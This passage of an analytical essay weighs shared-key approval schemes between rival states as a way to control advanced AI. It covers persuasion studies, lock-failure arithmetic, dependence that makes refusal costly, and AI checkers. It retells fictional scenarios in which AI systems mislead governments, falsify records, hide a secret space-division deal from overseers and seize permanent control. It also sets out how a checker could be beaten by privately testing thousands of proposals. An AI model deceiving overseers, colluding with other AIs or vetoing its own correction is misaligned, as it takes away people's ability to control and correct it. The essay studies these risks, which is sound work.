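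Other evidence is more mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI systems and people, but it covered few studies, and their results varied widely. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health, and compared the effects with those of one-sided information cards. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed by subject and country. Manipulative tactics did not reliably predict success, so a monitor that only counted such tactics could miss the most effective conversations.

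All these participants were members of the public, and most were discussing matters on which changing their minds had no consequences for them. A trained keyholder who expects manipulation and must justify a signature to a government may be harder to persuade. But nobody has run such a study with a system that understands people much better than current models do.

### Several keyholders and one adviser

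Requiring several people to approve a request helps most when each is already reliable. Suppose three keyholders each wrongly approve 5 per cent of dangerous requests, and their errors are independent. All three would wrongly approve the same request 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, or once in 8,000 dangerous requests. The table shows how this protection changes if the system is better at misleading them.

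| Chance that one keyholder wrongly approves | Chance that a 2-of-3 lock opens | Chance that a 3-of-3 lock opens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.0125% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 48% | 47% | 11% |
| 60% | 65% | 22% |

AI systems won over 48 per cent of opponents in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. If a system had the same chance of persuading each keyholder, a 2-of-3 lock would be hardly better than a single keyholder. Above 50 per cent it would be worse, because the system could usually persuade two of the three. Requiring all three to agree still helps, unless the system can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 11 per cent chance of persuading all three, the probability of opening the 3-of-3 lock within ten attempts would be about 69 per cent.

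Independent judgement is harder to achieve than simply having several keyholders. Suppose all three rely on one AI adviser that misleads them in 1 per cent of cases. They would then all approve about 1 in 100 dangerous requests, 80 times the rate in the first example. Adding more keyholders who consult the same adviser would not reduce this rate.

Using several AI advisers may help a little. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an online experiment with 348 people, small panels of AI advisers led to more accurate decisions than a single adviser, but larger panels brought no further benefit. For keyholders, it matters most that the advisers come from different developers and draw on different information.

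Rivalry between the states can provide some of the missing independence. If a system suggests a rule change that would favour A, B has its own reasons to look for a trap, whatever its adviser recommends. This protection is weakest when a proposal appears to benefit both states, and it fails if each state hears a different argument for the same action. In *AI 2027*, an American AI system persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, Chinese systems tell Beijing the same about the US, and both armies give their AI systems more control.

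### When refusal becomes too expensive

A keyholder may understand a request, distrust it and still approve it because refusing would do too much harm. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and refusing would do 10. Refusing is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 per cent. If the economy comes to depend on the system and refusing would do 300 units of harm, the threshold rises to 30 per cent. The keyholder has the same legal right to refuse but needs much stronger evidence to justify using it.

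*AI 2027* describes how officials might reach this point without extraordinary persuasion, and deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. In its fictional scenario, the system gives excellent advice, lobbies in ordinary ways and trades favours, until senior officials use it for hours every day. Losing it would feel to them like losing both their laptop at work and a best friend.

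In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a related scenario from 2026, governments enforce a treaty by switching off about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. Only 13 per cent had been serving outside customers, and the planners try to protect those services, but the economy still falls into disarray and some people discuss abandoning the treaty. The figures are invented and illustrate the problem without showing how likely it is.

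This worry predates these scenarios. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2014 that direct human control becomes harder when machines do nearly all productive work, including management. The same page gives the counterargument that people already use software far superior to them at many tasks without losing power to it. This is a good reason to doubt that dependence always leads to a loss of control. But dependence can make a veto hard to use even if the software has no aims of its own. For example, few governments would switch off their banks' computers over a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault.

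Shared keys can make it easier to refuse approval when keyholders fear falling behind a rival. In *AI 2027*, a committee of officials and company leaders votes 6 to 4 to keep using a system that may be working against them, partly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. If both countries' chips needed the same approval, neither country would lose its place in the race by stopping. Refusal would also be easier if the states kept older, trusted models running under fallback rules and practised working without the newest one. They would have to start before the newest model became essential, because dependence on it would make practice shutdowns harder, as well as real ones.

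### AI systems as keyholders

If people are too slow to check a capable system, the states could give some of the key shares to other AI systems. An AI keyholder could read every line of a proposed rule change within minutes and would not tire of routine requests. But it could also be persuaded, though in different ways than a person.

*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 216 medical cases that it had first answered correctly. When one physician proposed a specific wrong answer, the model abandoned the right one in 1.4 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 22 per cent when three physicians did so and 24 per cent when a review committee did. If the prompt stated that a clinical guideline supported the model's original answer, the rate fell to between 0 and 1.3 per cent, though the model never looked for the guideline. A false claim of authority could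 perhaps persuade an AI keyholder to approve a request just as easily, although GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may be harder to persuade.

Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI checker wrongly approves one dangerous proposal in 1,000. Three such checkers with independent errors would all approve a dangerous proposal about once in a billion times, but if one of three identical copies reading the same text approved it, the other two usually would too. A party with its own copy could also search in private for a dangerous proposal that the checker would approve. If it tried 5,000 versions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, it would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that passed, and could then submit only that one.

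Models from rival developers would share fewer flaws, but people might be unable to judge between them. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the US government orders two competing systems to examine each other for hidden aims. One is trustworthy and correctly accuses the other. The dishonest system has already altered its records and casts suspicion on its accuser, so human scientists find the results ambiguous.

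It may be safest to give an AI keyholder a veto but no power to approve anything by itself. A rule change would need signatures from both states and from an AI checker built by each state. A faulty or dishonest checker could then block useful work, but it could not release anything the human keyholders had refused. A state that controls the machine running a checker could retrain the checker or read its key share, so the checker is not an independent keyholder unless the hardware is secure against that state.

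AI systems might also become parties to an agreement, with interests of their own. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training advanced systems to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work and building institutions through which people could make credible contracts with them. A shared key could help enforce such a contract. For example, if people promised a system a compute budget, they might need its signature to cancel it. Giving the system a share of the key that controls its own retraining would be far riskier, because it could then veto attempts to correct its faults.

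### A successor that both sides build

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to settle their differences without a lasting need for shared keys. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a forum post, argues that two systems could merge into one that pursues a compromise between their goals, or build such a system together and hand their resources over to it. Neither would then have to trust the other's future promises, because they would no longer be separate parties.

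One objection is that today's AI systems have no clearly written list of goals to combine. The proposal's defenders reply that two systems could negotiate over the successor's design and test the result, much as companies negotiate a merger. The advantage for rival states is that a successor could carry out their agreement case by case, without a fixed set of chip rules or a vote on every request.

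Even a successor that served both sides faithfully would not keep giving them equal weight. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two players with different goals and beliefs who build one machine to act for both. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other, as each judges it by their own beliefs. Under such a policy, the machine gradually gives more weight to the player whose beliefs have predicted events better.

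Suppose states A and B start with equal weight. A thinks a new technology has an 80 per cent chance of working, and B thinks it has a 20 per cent chance. If it works, the machine multiplies A's weight by 0.8 and B's by 0.2, which gives A 80 per cent of the total weight and B 20 per cent. If it fails, the shares are reversed. Beforehand, each state expects its own share to average 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so both can welcome the arrangement. Afterwards, the loser has only 20 per cent and a strong reason to want its key back, so the commitment problem returns unless the states have made the handover irreversible.

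*AI 2027* includes a proposal for making such a handover gradually. The two countries would design a successor that is bound to obey their treaty, then replace the AI systems on both sides step by step while monitoring each other. If one country cheated when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already ran the successor, as well as all of its rival's. The deterrent would be weaker at the beginning, when a cheating country still controlled nearly all of its machines.

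The proposal depends on giving a superintelligence a chosen set of goals, and describes this as impossible today. In the scenario, the AI systems have learned how to do it by 2029, but humans have not. The American and Chinese systems then propose a successor called Consensus-1. The two governments believe that it will serve both their peoples, and they replace their old systems under international monitoring. The inspectors can confirm which system each chip is running, but not what its goals are. Consensus-1 turns out to have inherited a compromise between the two AI systems' own goals, and humans permanently lose control.

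The AI Futures Project's later scenario ends less badly. Three AI systems design a version of the Consensus-1 system that enforces both a public arms control treaty and a secret agreement to divide outer space among the three of them. The one representing the United States tells the White House about the secret agreement, but the other two hide it from the governments they advise. Those governments can read the treaty they sign but not the system that will enforce it.

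Human control over each system could make such deals harder. According to *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a system that people can shut down or change seemingly could not merge with one they can't control this way, because the other system could not rely on it to keep its side of the deal. The post treats this as a disadvantage, since a system that cannot join such coalitions may lose out to those that can. Rivals who hold a joint lock might see it as a benefit, if every powerful system is under such a lock.
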